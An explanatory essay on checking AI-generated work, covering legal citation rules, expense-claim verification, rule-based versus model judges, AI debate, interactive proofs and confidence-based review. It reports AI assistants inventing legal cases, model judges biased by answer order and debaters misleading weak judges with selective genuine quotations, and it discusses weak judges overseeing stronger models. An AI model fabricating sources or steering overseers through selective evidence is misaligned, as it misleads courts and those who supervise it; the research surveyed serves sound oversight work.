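Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this is happening to scientific reviewers. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many unreliable papers. AI has made papers much easier to write but not much easier to check. An author works out the argument once, but every reviewer and careful reader has to reconstruct it from the text. If 50 people spend two hours each, one paper takes 100 hours to check. Even then, they can't tell from the paper alone whether the experiments took place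 as described.

Ma's position paper doesn't measure reviewers' workloads, but it reports some signs of strain. In October 2025 the preprint site arXiv began accepting survey articles in computer science only after they had passed peer review. The rule protects arXiv's volunteer moderators by leaving more of the checking to journals and conferences. Reviewers can also pass the work on to AI. According to a report in *Nature* that Ma cites, AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

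Open-source software has a similar problem, because anyone can propose a change and the maintainers, often volunteers, must decide whether to accept it. The evidence is thinner here. A paper by He and colleagues cites Xu and colleagues, who found that the added output leaves more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. It also cites studies in which maintainers accepted a smaller share of the changes written by AI agents. A contributor loses little when a maintainer rejects a generated change, but the maintainer has still spent time reading it.

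An assistant can invent a legal case in seconds, and the work of discovering that it doesn't exist falls on the judge and the opposing side. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's rules on legal AI, puts the number of known incidents at more than 1,500 in one place and, citing a public database, at more than 2,293 in another. Both counts include only the fabrications that someone caught, and neither measures the share of filings that contain them.

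Software can't yet take over this work completely. Liu and colleagues, whom Williams cites, tested systems for finding faulty citations. The most sensitive one found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones, so a person would still have to look up many correct ones.

### What the law asks of lawyers

Courts have responded by making whoever files a document responsible for checking it. Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, people who use AI must "carefully review" their filings and independently make sure they contain no invented cases. By signing, they certify that they have done so, and the court may punish them if they haven't.

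In the cost model, a penalty raises the signer's share of the loss. The worker who bore only 100 of the 400 had no reason to do a 10-minute check. If everything else stays the same, the check becomes worthwhile once the worker bears more than 155. A penalty has this effect only if the worker expects somebody to notice the error.

National guidance from the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify in proportion to the tool and the task. When verification is costly, Williams identifies five options for a lawyer:

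1. Decline the task.
2. Do the task without the tool.
3. Split the task up, and use the tool only for parts where its reliability is known and the output can be verified.
4. Use the tool and verify everything, even if this means redoing the work.
5. Verify what can be verified, accept the remaining risk and certify the filing.

A lawyer may not rely on the tool without any verification or review. In the example with the 50-minute check, this duty rules out unchecked use, which has the lowest total so far at 40 minutes. Working by hand comes to 60 minutes and a full check to 60.4. The fifth option may come to much less. If a 5-minute look at the citations finds half of the errors, the total is 5 + 1.5 + 20 = 26.5 minutes. But 5% of the filings the lawyer signs would then contain an error, and she could still be liable for it.

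To choose sensibly, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at the task (p), how serious the failures are (L) and how likely she is to notice them (d). Williams argues that nobody has measured all three for generative AI in legal work, and that the rules rely instead on training, checklists and instructions to review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material.

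The missing evidence matters less for quick checks. With the same L and r as before, a one-minute lookup that always catches an invented case is worth doing if more than about one citation in 370 is invented. A lawyer can decide that without a precise error rate, but she needs one to decide how long to spend checking whether the assistant has misinterpreted real cases. To find out whether the assistant left out a case that the court is bound to follow, she may have to repeat the research.

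### Unequal burdens

In New York the same duties apply to people who represent themselves in court. A lawyer may have a subscription to a legal database and years of practice in reading cases. Someone without either might need 50 minutes for a check that finds only 40% of the errors. By the formula above, that check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.4 × 370 = 14.8 minutes, so the litigant has to spend far more time on it than it is likely to save. Doing the work by hand or hiring a lawyer may not be realistic alternatives. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

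Unchecked AI output can also widen differences between its users. In a field experiment, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The stronger entrepreneurs did better with it and the weaker ones did worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) suggests that an institution can reduce the difference by checking the material once for everybody. It describes a first-year economics course at a British university where, in 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for the half of the course on macroeconomics. A tutor the students knew checked everything against the slides and readings before release, and corrected or regenerated weak sections. Producing and checking the material took about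 two and a half hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. If every student had spent ten minutes checking it, they would have spent 14 hours in total.

The students received nothing similar for microeconomics, and the previous year's students had received nothing for either half. Dang and Nguyen therefore compared how the gap in marks between the two halves changed from one year to the next. Marks are out of 50, and 30 is the boundary for an upper-second, the grade that many employers require.

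| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics, average mark | 34.12 | 34.85 (with AI material) |
| Microeconomics, average mark | 35.87 | 34.26 |
| Macroeconomics, share below 30 | 23.5% | 10.6% (with AI material) |
| Microeconomics, share below 30 | 7.1% | 18.8% |

Relative to microeconomics, the average macroeconomics mark rose by 2.34, and the share of marks below 30 fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three quarters of the average gain came from the weakest fifth of students. When Dang and Nguyen removed the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, the average gain was no longer statistically significant, but the fall in marks below 30 remained significant.

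However, more than two thirds of the average gain, and almost half of the change at the 30-mark boundary, came from worse results in microeconomics. The students took both halves in one exam, so they may have spent more of their revision time on the half with new material. Dang and Nguyen think this is unlikely, partly because students who did well in one half also tended to do well in the other, but they can't rule it out.

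The study also can't show that checked material helps weaker students more than unchecked material does, because no group received the same podcasts and guides unchecked. The weakest students might have benefited just as much from extra material to replay on a long commute, or from quizzes that made them practise, without the tutor's corrections.

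## Machine checks that state what they have and have not checked

The tutor on that course checked everything by hand. A company with thousands of expense claims would want software to do most of the checking, but this is safe only if people can see what the software left unchecked. One way to arrange it has five steps:

1. Break the assistant's answer into separate claims, and add any claims that the decision depends on but the answer leaves out.
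2. Sort the claims by what would settle each one.
3. Run a fixed rule wherever somebody can define the error exactly.
4. Use a model judge only to compare meanings.
5. Mark every claim that depends on a missing outside fact as unchecked.

Suppose the assistant writes: "Approve $186. The employee took a client to dinner, and $46.50 a head is within the limit." The machine check gives each claim its own status line.

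| Claim | What would settle it | Status line |
|---|---|---|
| The items add up to $186 | Receipt and arithmetic | Calculated: 132 + 36 + 18 = 186. A model read the amounts from the photograph. |
| The cost per head is within the limit | Receipt and policy | Calculated: 186 ÷ 4 = 46.50, limit 50. Number of diners taken from the receipt. |
| The limit for client meals applies to a meal of this description | Meaning of the form and the policy | Model judgement: "dinner with client" describes a client meal. No person has reviewed this. |
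| A client attended | Outside fact | Not checked. The only evidence is the employee's statement. |
| The receipt is genuine | Outside fact | Not checked. |
| Nobody has claimed for this dinner before | Records of past claims | Not checked. The assistant had no access to past claims. |

The last two claims don't appear in the assistant's answer. A program that only split the answer into claims would miss them, so someone who knows the task has to list in advance what an approval depends on.

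The status lines also record where the numbers came from, because a correct calculation can start from a misread photograph. If the model read the $18 as $13, the total would be $181 and wouldn't match the claim, so the program would catch the mistake. But if it read four diners as five, the cost would come to $37.20 a head and nothing would look wrong.

"Approve" depends on every row, so its status can't be better than that of the weakest row. Eigner and colleagues use a similar rule when they audit research claims. If several verdicts apply to one claim, they report the worst.

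### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

Zhang, Huang and Qiu built a system of this kind for computer networks (*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, 2026). Each AI agent can see and change the settings of only its own router, a device that directs network traffic. The router may accept a command even though the change hasn't worked across the network.

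The system therefore starts with a list of the observations that would show the job is done. Each entry specifies the router, the exact query and the result that counts as success. If two routers have to recognise each other as neighbours, the list needs an observation from each of them. Trusted software collects the observations and records the source and time of each. If the settings change later, all the observations are out of date and the software has to collect them again.

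The team tested this with 27 files of observations that looked satisfactory but had a fault. Some came from the wrong router, some contained a substituted record, and some dated from before the network broke. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while the fixed rules on source and date rejected them all. Adding a model verifier to the rules did not change the result.

A second experiment compared fixed rules with model judges on faults that were visible in the files. The team took six sound files and made four altered copies of each, one for each of these faults:

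- The file contains an outdated snapshot of the network.
- It attributes a result to a command that isn't on the list.
- A later observation contradicts an earlier one.
- It presents a monitoring summary as raw output from a router.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times without knowing which were altered. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones. A rule-based checker accepted the sound files and rejected all the altered ones.

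The test favored the rules, because the team wrote them for exactly the four kinds of fault in the 24 files. The perfect score shows that fixed rules can catch an error somebody has already described, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a fifth kind. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, so a stronger judge might do much better. Each model gave the same verdict on a file all three times, so asking it again and taking a vote wouldn't have helped.

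### Where fixed rules go wrong

Fixed rules make mistakes of their own when the person writing them defines an error too narrowly or too broadly. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested a rule-based checker on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chooses the best cards for somebody's spending, and a language model explains the choice. Along with its text, the model fills in a list of its claims and the evidence, names and numbers behind each one. Four rules check the list:

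1. The cited evidence exists.
2. Every name is on a list of allowed names.
3. Every number exactly matches a number in the evidence.
4. The type of evidence suits the type of claim. For instance, a claim that a card's fee is worth paying has to cite a break-even calculation.

The third rule compares strings of characters, so it rejected 2400.0 when the evidence contained 2400.00. Three people rated a sample of 25 claims, and all three accepted four claims that the checker rejected, mainly for this reason. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would fix this case. But people also write "$2,400" and "about 2.4 thousand", and each variation a rule allows makes it easier for a wrong number to pass.

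The same rule is also too loose, because it accepts a number that appears anywhere in the evidence. It would accept "the drinks cost $132" because $132 appears on the dinner receipt, even though that is the price of the food. A better rule would match each amount to its label.

The checker also reads only the list that the model filled in, not the text itself. One claim that all three raters rejected passed the check because the model had put an unsupported phrase in the text and left the matching fields empty.

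The share of claims that fail such rules is therefore a poor measure of how often a model is wrong. Before any corrections, 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed at least one rule, but Gupta warns that these are not rates of false statements. After each model had one chance to correct its list, at least 97% of the claims that still failed broke the fourth rule, and a claim that cites the wrong type of evidence may still be true.

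Gupta's system deletes the claims that fail its checks and shows the user the rest. This left about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations empty. Deletion would be a bad policy for the expense claim. The statement that a client attended is the one the finance department most needs to see, and marking it as unchecked keeps it visible.

Gupta also tried GPT-4o as a judge of which explanation in a pair was more useful. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose whichever explanation came first in 83% of its verdicts, and in 66% of pairs its choice changed with the order. In nearly all of those pairs, it must have chosen the first explanation both times, since 66% plus half of the other 34% is 83%. The judge didn't see the evidence, so this didn't test its accuracy, but a fixed rule would at least give the same result in either order.

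### Combining rules and judges

Experts have labelled many translations of mathematics into Lean, the proof assistant, as right or wrong, so these translations are a good test of combining rules with judges. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combined model judges with two mechanical checks and flagged a translation if any judge or check found a problem. The table compares this method with a single model judge and with LeanScorer, which has a model score each component of a statement. The first figure is the share of accepted translations that were wrong, and the figure in brackets is the share of right translations that the method flagged.

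| Collection | GPT-5.5 alone | LeanScorer | Combined checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% (17.6%) | 10.8% (54.4%) | 4.8% (45.1%) |
| Graduate textbooks | 4.4% (11.4%) | 4.0% (31.4%) | 1.9% (38.4%) |
| Undergraduate problems | 14.8% (8.0%) | 12.6% (27.6%) | 9.2% (14.7%) |

The combined method flags anything that any of its parts flags, so it will always flag more right translations than each part alone. But this strictness doesn't explain the whole improvement, because in two of the collections LeanScorer flagged more right translations than the combined method and still accepted a larger share of wrong ones. The improvement was largest on special functions, the team's own collection, which includes errors modelled on the team's past mistakes, so that result may overstate how well the method works.

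The first mechanical check puts numbers into a formula. One textbook statement implied, for the function eᶻ, that there is a constant C with

|z| ≤ C|z|²

for every z of size 1 or less. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches zero. The model judges had called the translation faithful, and they were right, because it reproduced the textbook's mistake exactly. Comparing the two texts couldn't reveal that both were false.

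The second check looks for proofs that don't depend on what they are supposed to prove. One Lean statement assumed a list of certain points from left to right, starting with the leftmost. No such list exists, because there is always another point further left. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepted a proof, as did every model judge that read the translation. The mechanical check replaced the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and found that the proof still worked.

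Model judges are still necessary because the mechanical checks apply to only some statements and can't establish whether a true formula is the one intended in the textbook. But model judges shouldn't make the final decision. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that they make some of their errors with high confidence, and concluded that no automated judge should make a consequential decision alone.

### Labels that match the evidence

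Each kind of check supports a different conclusion, so each needs its own label. Eigner and colleagues set wording rules for this in mathematics.

| Label | Evidence required | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Proved" | A general proof or an exact certificate | The formal statement differs from what the author meant. |
| "Checked on examples" | The claim held in the cases tried | ab = a + b + 1 is true for a = 2 and b = 3, but false for most other numbers. |
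| "Numerically supported" | A calculation with rounded numbers | e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number, but it isn't one. |

The rules also forbid calling a statistical result a proof, or a program "verified" when it has only compiled. If a tool is unavailable, the run stops and reports the reason, so nobody can mistake a missing check for a passed one.

The word "verified" alone is misleading because it leaves out what was checked and against what. In Gupta's system, a "verified" claim is one whose list entries match the evidence, regardless of the accompanying text. Gupta warns companies not to present the label as a guarantee of accuracy. In the library of special functions that Mei and Douglas are building, "verified" means that a translation passed the checks on its meaning. The library contains 1,142 statements with complete proofs but only 641 with the "verified" tag,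 so at least 501 have a proof that Lean accepts but no confirmation that they are the right statements. Readers who are used to hearing that Lean "verifies" proofs would probably expect all 1,142 to have the tag.

On the expense claim, a green tick beside "$186" would be accurate if it referred to the sum, but a busy manager would probably take it to cover the dinner. If the restaurant signed its receipts digitally, software could also confirm that the receipt came from the restaurant and that nobody had altered it since. This would settle one of the unchecked rows in the table, but not whether a client attended. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about routers, where a signature can show which device sent a report but not that the report is true.

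It is uncertain how much harm a wrong label does. The closest evidence is the experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which even randomly assigned confidence labels swayed people. This suggests that an undeserved "verified" would too. But a confidence label is an estimate, while a status line describes a check that took place, and people may respond to them differently. The experiment also can't show whether "Not checked. The only evidence is the employee's statement" would lead anyone to telephone the client.

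### Debates with confirmed quotations

A person may also have to judge an answer about a document they don't have time to read. Researchers have studied a version of this in which software checks that quotations appear in the document, and a person or a weaker model decides what the quotations show.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. The stories were about 28,000 characters long, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two people who could see the story defended opposing answers, and could include short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, whom the team told to defend the wrong answer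 half the time.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser. They nearly always started close to 50%, so without help they would have been guessing. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% with a single adviser).

Accuracy also leaves out how confident the judges were and how long they took. The team scored each judge by

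log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Somebody who answers "50%" immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates between people but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, so those judges would have scored better by not listening to anybody. This is possible even when most verdicts are right, because the score heavily penalises a judge who is confident and wrong.

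Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters with a similar set-up. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most likely to persuade.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
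| A single adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, apparently because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. These models are now old, but the contrast is interesting because people would worry about persuasiveness in a stronger model.

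Both studies compare debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time, which is much worse than a typical assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people's prior beliefs affect this kind of supervision, notes that other researchers have criticised this baseline. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything it writes does better than the 84% in the first study. But that person also accepts all its errors, so the debate results matter most when there is already some reason to doubt the answer.

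### What a confirmed quotation adds

The software confirms a quotation by a simple fixed rule, searching the story for the exact words. This prevents a debater from making up a passage. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, the debater with the wrong answer could describe a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

They also tested how much the quotations contribute, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. So the unchecked arguments helped the wrong side on balance. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, even after being told to trust only verified ones.

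A genuine quotation can still mislead. Suppose an adviser who wants the company to approve the dinner quotes an email from the client: "Tuesday at seven works for me." The software confirms that the quotation is genuine, but the next email, which the adviser doesn't quote, reads "Sorry, I have to cancel." Something similar happened with the single advisers in the study by Michael and colleagues. In 52% of the sessions where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer.

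An opponent helps because they can quote the second email. Showing that an adviser has left something out normally requires the whole document, but an opponent who has found the missing passage can quote it to the judge in one line. This depends on the opponent finding the passage. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer hadn't used important evidence when it was needed. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error in their debates was weak arguments from the debater with the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations.

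Two debaters who quote everything relevant may still leave the judge with a false impression, which an exact-match rule can't detect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that framing affects how people interpret true evidence, so a judge can confirm the right facts and still adopt an interpretation a debater chose for them.

The stories also make the task easier in one respect than most real ones, because a story is the final authority on what happened in it, so a quotation from it settles the matter. Emails may not show who came to dinner. If the client cancelled by telephone, both debaters could quote the emails accurately and neither could show what happened.

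### Later debate experiments

Newer studies have moved from stories to real-world questions on which judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after talking to a single adviser. Debate also led to more accurate judgements overall, both for these people and for sceptics.

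*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, which still left more than four in ten judgements wrong. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit. When weaker models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to a decline.

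A weak judge may become a bigger problem as assistants improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the supervised system got stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two advisers instead cooperate to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can check. For the dinner, that point might be whether a particular email exists. It might also be whether the client was there, in which case the advisers have at least identified the right question.

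### Questioning an assistant as an interactive proof

A person can also question a single assistant instead of hearing two sides. In what computer scientists call an interactive proof, a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claims by asking questions the prover can't predict. The verifier in the classical theory is a program that never makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace that program with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

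Their example is a conference schedule that an assistant claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that has to be true, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. In each round she picks one requirement at random, asks the assistant for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. A failed check ends the review, and she rejects the claim. A passed check adds evidence, and the amount depends on two numbers:

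- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that she carries the check out correctly.

Together they limit the probability that a false claim passes a check to

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. If she accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, no matter how the assistant answers.

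Suppose at least a fifth of the requirements fail whenever the schedule has a conflict. Then q is 0.8. If the organiser never makes mistakes and wants δ to be 5%, she needs 14 passes, because 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044. If she does only 90% of checks correctly, q̄ rises to 0.82 and she needs 16 passes.

Her mistakes can also make her reject a good schedule. If the assistant always answers properly, the theory guarantees that she accepts a true claim with a probability of at least 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. At 99% reliability she needs 14 passes, and the guarantee rises to about 87%. The actual probabilities may be higher, since a mistake doesn't always produce a rejection, but each added check gives a fallible checker another chance to reject a good schedule.

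Random checks are a poor way to find a single error. If only one of 100 requirements fails, q is 0.99 and the organiser needs 299 passes, so it would be quicker to check all 100 once. Random checks work well when any error affects many of the possible checks. For example, a checker can test whether C is the product of two matrices A and B by picking a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, each test takes around 30,000 multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a million.

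In the paper's experiments, a second language model played the role of the human judge. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The theory also takes c as given, and people may be less reliable at small checks than one would hope. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some bad arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

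The formula also shows why asking the assistant more questions can't settle who was at the dinner. The paperwork is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the claim passes every comparison with it either way. That makes q, and therefore q̄, equal to 1, however careful the person is. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1, so after a hundred questions it is still 1.

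## Placing human verification where outside facts decide

A phone call to the client can supply evidence that the paperwork can't. Suppose clients, when asked, confirm 95% of real dinners and 2% of invented ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the dinner was real by 95/2, or 47.5. If half of such claims are real, the probability rises from 50% to about 98%.

A company that lets software check its receipts therefore has to decide which claims to *escalate* (pass from the automatic check to a person), where that person should look, and what to record afterwards.

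### What the reviewer has to consult

When the input doesn't settle a question, the reviewer needs a source that the person making the claim doesn't control and that would probably differ if the claim were false. The client is such a source, provided the reviewer takes the phone number from the company's customer records, because a number written on the expense form might belong to one of the friends.

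| Unchecked claim | Where to look | A check that adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A client attended | The client | Rereading the words "dinner with client" |
| The receipt is genuine | The restaurant's own copy of the bill | Adding up the receipt again |
| Nobody has claimed for this dinner before | The company's past claims | Asking an assistant that can't see past claims |

Showing reviewers the assistant's evidence helps them check only some of its claims. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for food scientists that draws on a database of facts about foods, chemicals and diseases. Software extracted many of these facts from more than 155,000 papers. The system shows the evidence before the answer, and users can trace many facts back to a sentence in a paper. In a trial with six people experienced in food science, participants used their own knowledge to spot gaps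 in the database and one possible extraction error. But users couldn't verify a fact that was missing from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge.

Users also have to notice what the system didn't look up. When somebody asked an earlier version why spinach is good for gout, its table of search terms listed gout but not spinach, and the missing row was the only sign of the problem.

### Four decisions for a person

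Eigner and colleagues designed their framework for checking AI-produced research in bulk. Software runs the checks without stopping to ask questions, and a person makes decisions at four points:

1. Before the run, they state the claims, the conditions for accepting them, and any interpretation the software must not choose for itself.
2. After the tools have run, they review the interpretations the software chose and any check that only partly matches its claim.
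3. After an audit has compared the checks with the claims, they decide what to do about each mismatch. They can order another attempt, accept the mismatch with a label, openly change the claim, or stop and report what is missing.
4. At the end, they accept or reject the verdicts, and confirm doubtful entries in a record of which decisions came from the person and which from the AI.

The software applies published rules for interpreting common ambiguities before it has any results, so it can't pick whichever reading is easiest to confirm. If one reading could be true and another false, it splits the claim and checks both.

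The team tested this rule on the ambiguous figure of 0.37 mentioned earlier. The full claim is that the largest value of

f(x) = xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0,

is 0.37. The slope of f is (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is positive before x = 1 and negative after it, so the largest value is f(1) = 1/e, or about 0.3679. The exact reading is therefore false and the rounded one true. Two of the three tools proved both results, and the third, MATLAB, couldn't settle either reading. If the author meant the exact value, she should print 1/e instead.

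The same rule would help with expenses. Suppose the guest at dinner was a prospective customer, and the policy doesn't define "client". An assistant that splits the claim would report that the limit applies only if prospective customers count as clients. A finance manager could then decide the question once, and the software could apply the decision to later claims.

The team's second example, a partial match, was the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. MATLAB checked six cases, one for each remainder n can leave when divided by 6. These cases do cover every natural number, but the argument for that was only in a code comment, which MATLAB didn't check, so the software flagged the result for a person to check.

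Eigner and colleagues suggest that people look first at split claims, partial matches, refuted or inconclusive results, and disagreements between tools. They admit that a claim that every tool misreads in the same way will show none of these signs. This is a serious risk in their own system, because one AI writes the checks for all the tools and would also write the audit. They recommend having a different model or a human reviewer repeat the audit on a sample. So far they have run only the tools, and only on these two claims. They haven't measured how many errors the whole procedure would catch or how long it would take.

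The four decisions mainly settle what a claim means and whether a check addressed it. The team says facts about the world still need to be compared with data.

### How much reviewing a confidence score saves

Many companies would like the assistant to indicate which of its answers need a person. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja measured how much reviewing this would save on his six kinds of financial document work. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, which produced 5,093 scored items:

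- *Plain*: the model just does the task.
- *Citations and confidence*: the model also cites a passage for each item, states how confident it is, and declines to answer if the document doesn't support an answer.
- *Self-checking*: the model does all this, then rereads its output against the source and corrects it.

A reviewer starts with the lowest-confidence items and stops when confidence reaches a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of all items, then tested it on the other half.

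| Set-up | Accuracy | Share to review | Combinations of model and task within the error limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain set-up's figure is 100% because, without confidence scores, the reviewer can't choose what to skip and has to review everything. This is also why the set-up always stayed within the limit.

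The 49% saving is real, but it probably comes from the confidence scores alone. The method used only confidence to decide what to review, and the experiment added citations and confidence together, so its results don't show whether citations saved any reviewing. The figure also seems to depend on reviewers catching every error they look at, which people don't do.

In Ahuja's results, self-checking broke the error limit in four combinations, and the set-up with citations and confidence broke it in three. These figures don't support the claim in his abstract that self-checking was the only set-up that failed to hold the limit. A difference of one combination is also far too small to show that self-checking is riskier. The stronger objection to self-checking is that it took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up without any detectable gain in accuracy.

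Another result suggests that the self-checking thresholds were too lax. Ahuja also calculated the smallest share a reviewer could have checked if they had known where the errors were. For self-checking this was 47%, more than the 44% that the thresholds selected. A real reviewer shouldn't normally be able to check less than one who knows where the errors are, though the two figures may cover different cases.

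The confidence scores were weak at separating right items from wrong ones. One measure is how often a randomly chosen right item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.63 with citations and confidence and 0.65 with self-checking, and on summaries of real filings it was only 0.52. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing for more human validation, that confidence scores and self-checks measure a model's internal state, not whether its answer is true.

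### Why a threshold can fail on new cases

A threshold can do well in a trial by luck. If 3% of the items above a firm's threshold were wrong, a trial of 100 such items would still find no errors about one time in 20, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048. The risk is greater if the firm compares many thresholds and keeps the one that saves the most work, because that choice favours thresholds that happened to do well on the trial cases.

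A larger trial reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if later cases differ from those in the trial. The developer may update the model, or a supplier may change its invoices. Employees may also learn which claims go through without a phone call.

### Confidence, type of fact and random audit

Companies can also decide in advance that claims about certain types of fact always go to a person. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. For the dinner, a program would check the sum and a person would check who attended, however confident the model was about either.

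Ahuja's results show how much the type of task can matter. Every model in every set-up extracted fixed details from fund documents without error, while average accuracy on reconciling account balances was only 79.9%. A firm could therefore skip most of the extraction checks, even with the plain set-up. It would first need to confirm the result on its own documents, because the test documents were synthetic and unusually clean.

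Escalating by type can take a lot of time. If a company has 2,000 client dinners a year and each call takes five minutes, checking them all takes about 167 hours. Calling only about the larger bills would save time, but employees could keep their false claims small.

A random audit takes a sample of the claims that the system accepted, whatever their type or confidence.

| Method | What goes to a person | Main weakness |
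|---|---|---|
| By confidence | Answers with low confidence | It misses errors the model is confident about |
| By type of fact | Every claim of a chosen type | It can be slow, and misses errors in the types left to machines |
| Random audit | A sample of accepted claims | It leaves most individual errors in place |

Suppose 5% of accepted claims are false and the company audits 60 accepted claims. There is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that the sample contains at least one false claim, but whether the reviewer finds it depends on where they look.

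| What the reviewer does | Share of false claims recognised | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads the receipt and form | 0% | 0% |
| Phones the client, with some mistakes | 80% | 91% |
| Phones the client, with no mistakes | 100% | 95% |

If a reviewer properly checks 60 claims and finds nothing wrong, that is good evidence that fewer than 5% are false. Only rereading the paperwork can be worse than not auditing at all, because the reviewer will also find nothing wrong and may report the same conclusion with no evidence for it.

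Even a good audit catches few of the false claims. If 100 of the 2,000 claims are false, a sample of 60 includes, on average, only three of them and misses the other 97. The audit is mainly useful for estimating how common false claims are, and it may discourage people from making them. If a claim has a 3% chance of being audited and the audit always finds the truth, an employee who invents a $186 dinner loses on average when the penalty is worth more than about $6,000, which is less than losing a job would cost most people.

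An audit can also reveal confident errors, misreadings shared by every tool, and thresholds that have stopped working, which the other methods tend to miss. A sensible design would therefore use a claim's type to decide whether a person must always check it, use confidence to order the work on claims that can be checked against the documents, and audit a sample of whatever the system accepts. Audits need large samples to catch rare errors. If only 1% of claims are false, the company needs a sample of about 300 for the same 95% chance of including at least one false claim.

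### Recording who checked what

A *sign-off record* lists who checked an answer, when, and what they compared it with. Formal mathematics is a useful model because somebody has to confirm that a Lean statement means the same as the original.

*ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) presents a library of economics and computing papers that an AI system translated into Lean. A review screen shows the paper's statement beside the Lean version, along with an AI translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The reviewer marks whether they match. The library stores the reviewer's identity, the time, any comments and a hash of the Lean statement, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing the text almost certainly changes the hash, so if someone later edits the statement, the old approval no longer matches it.

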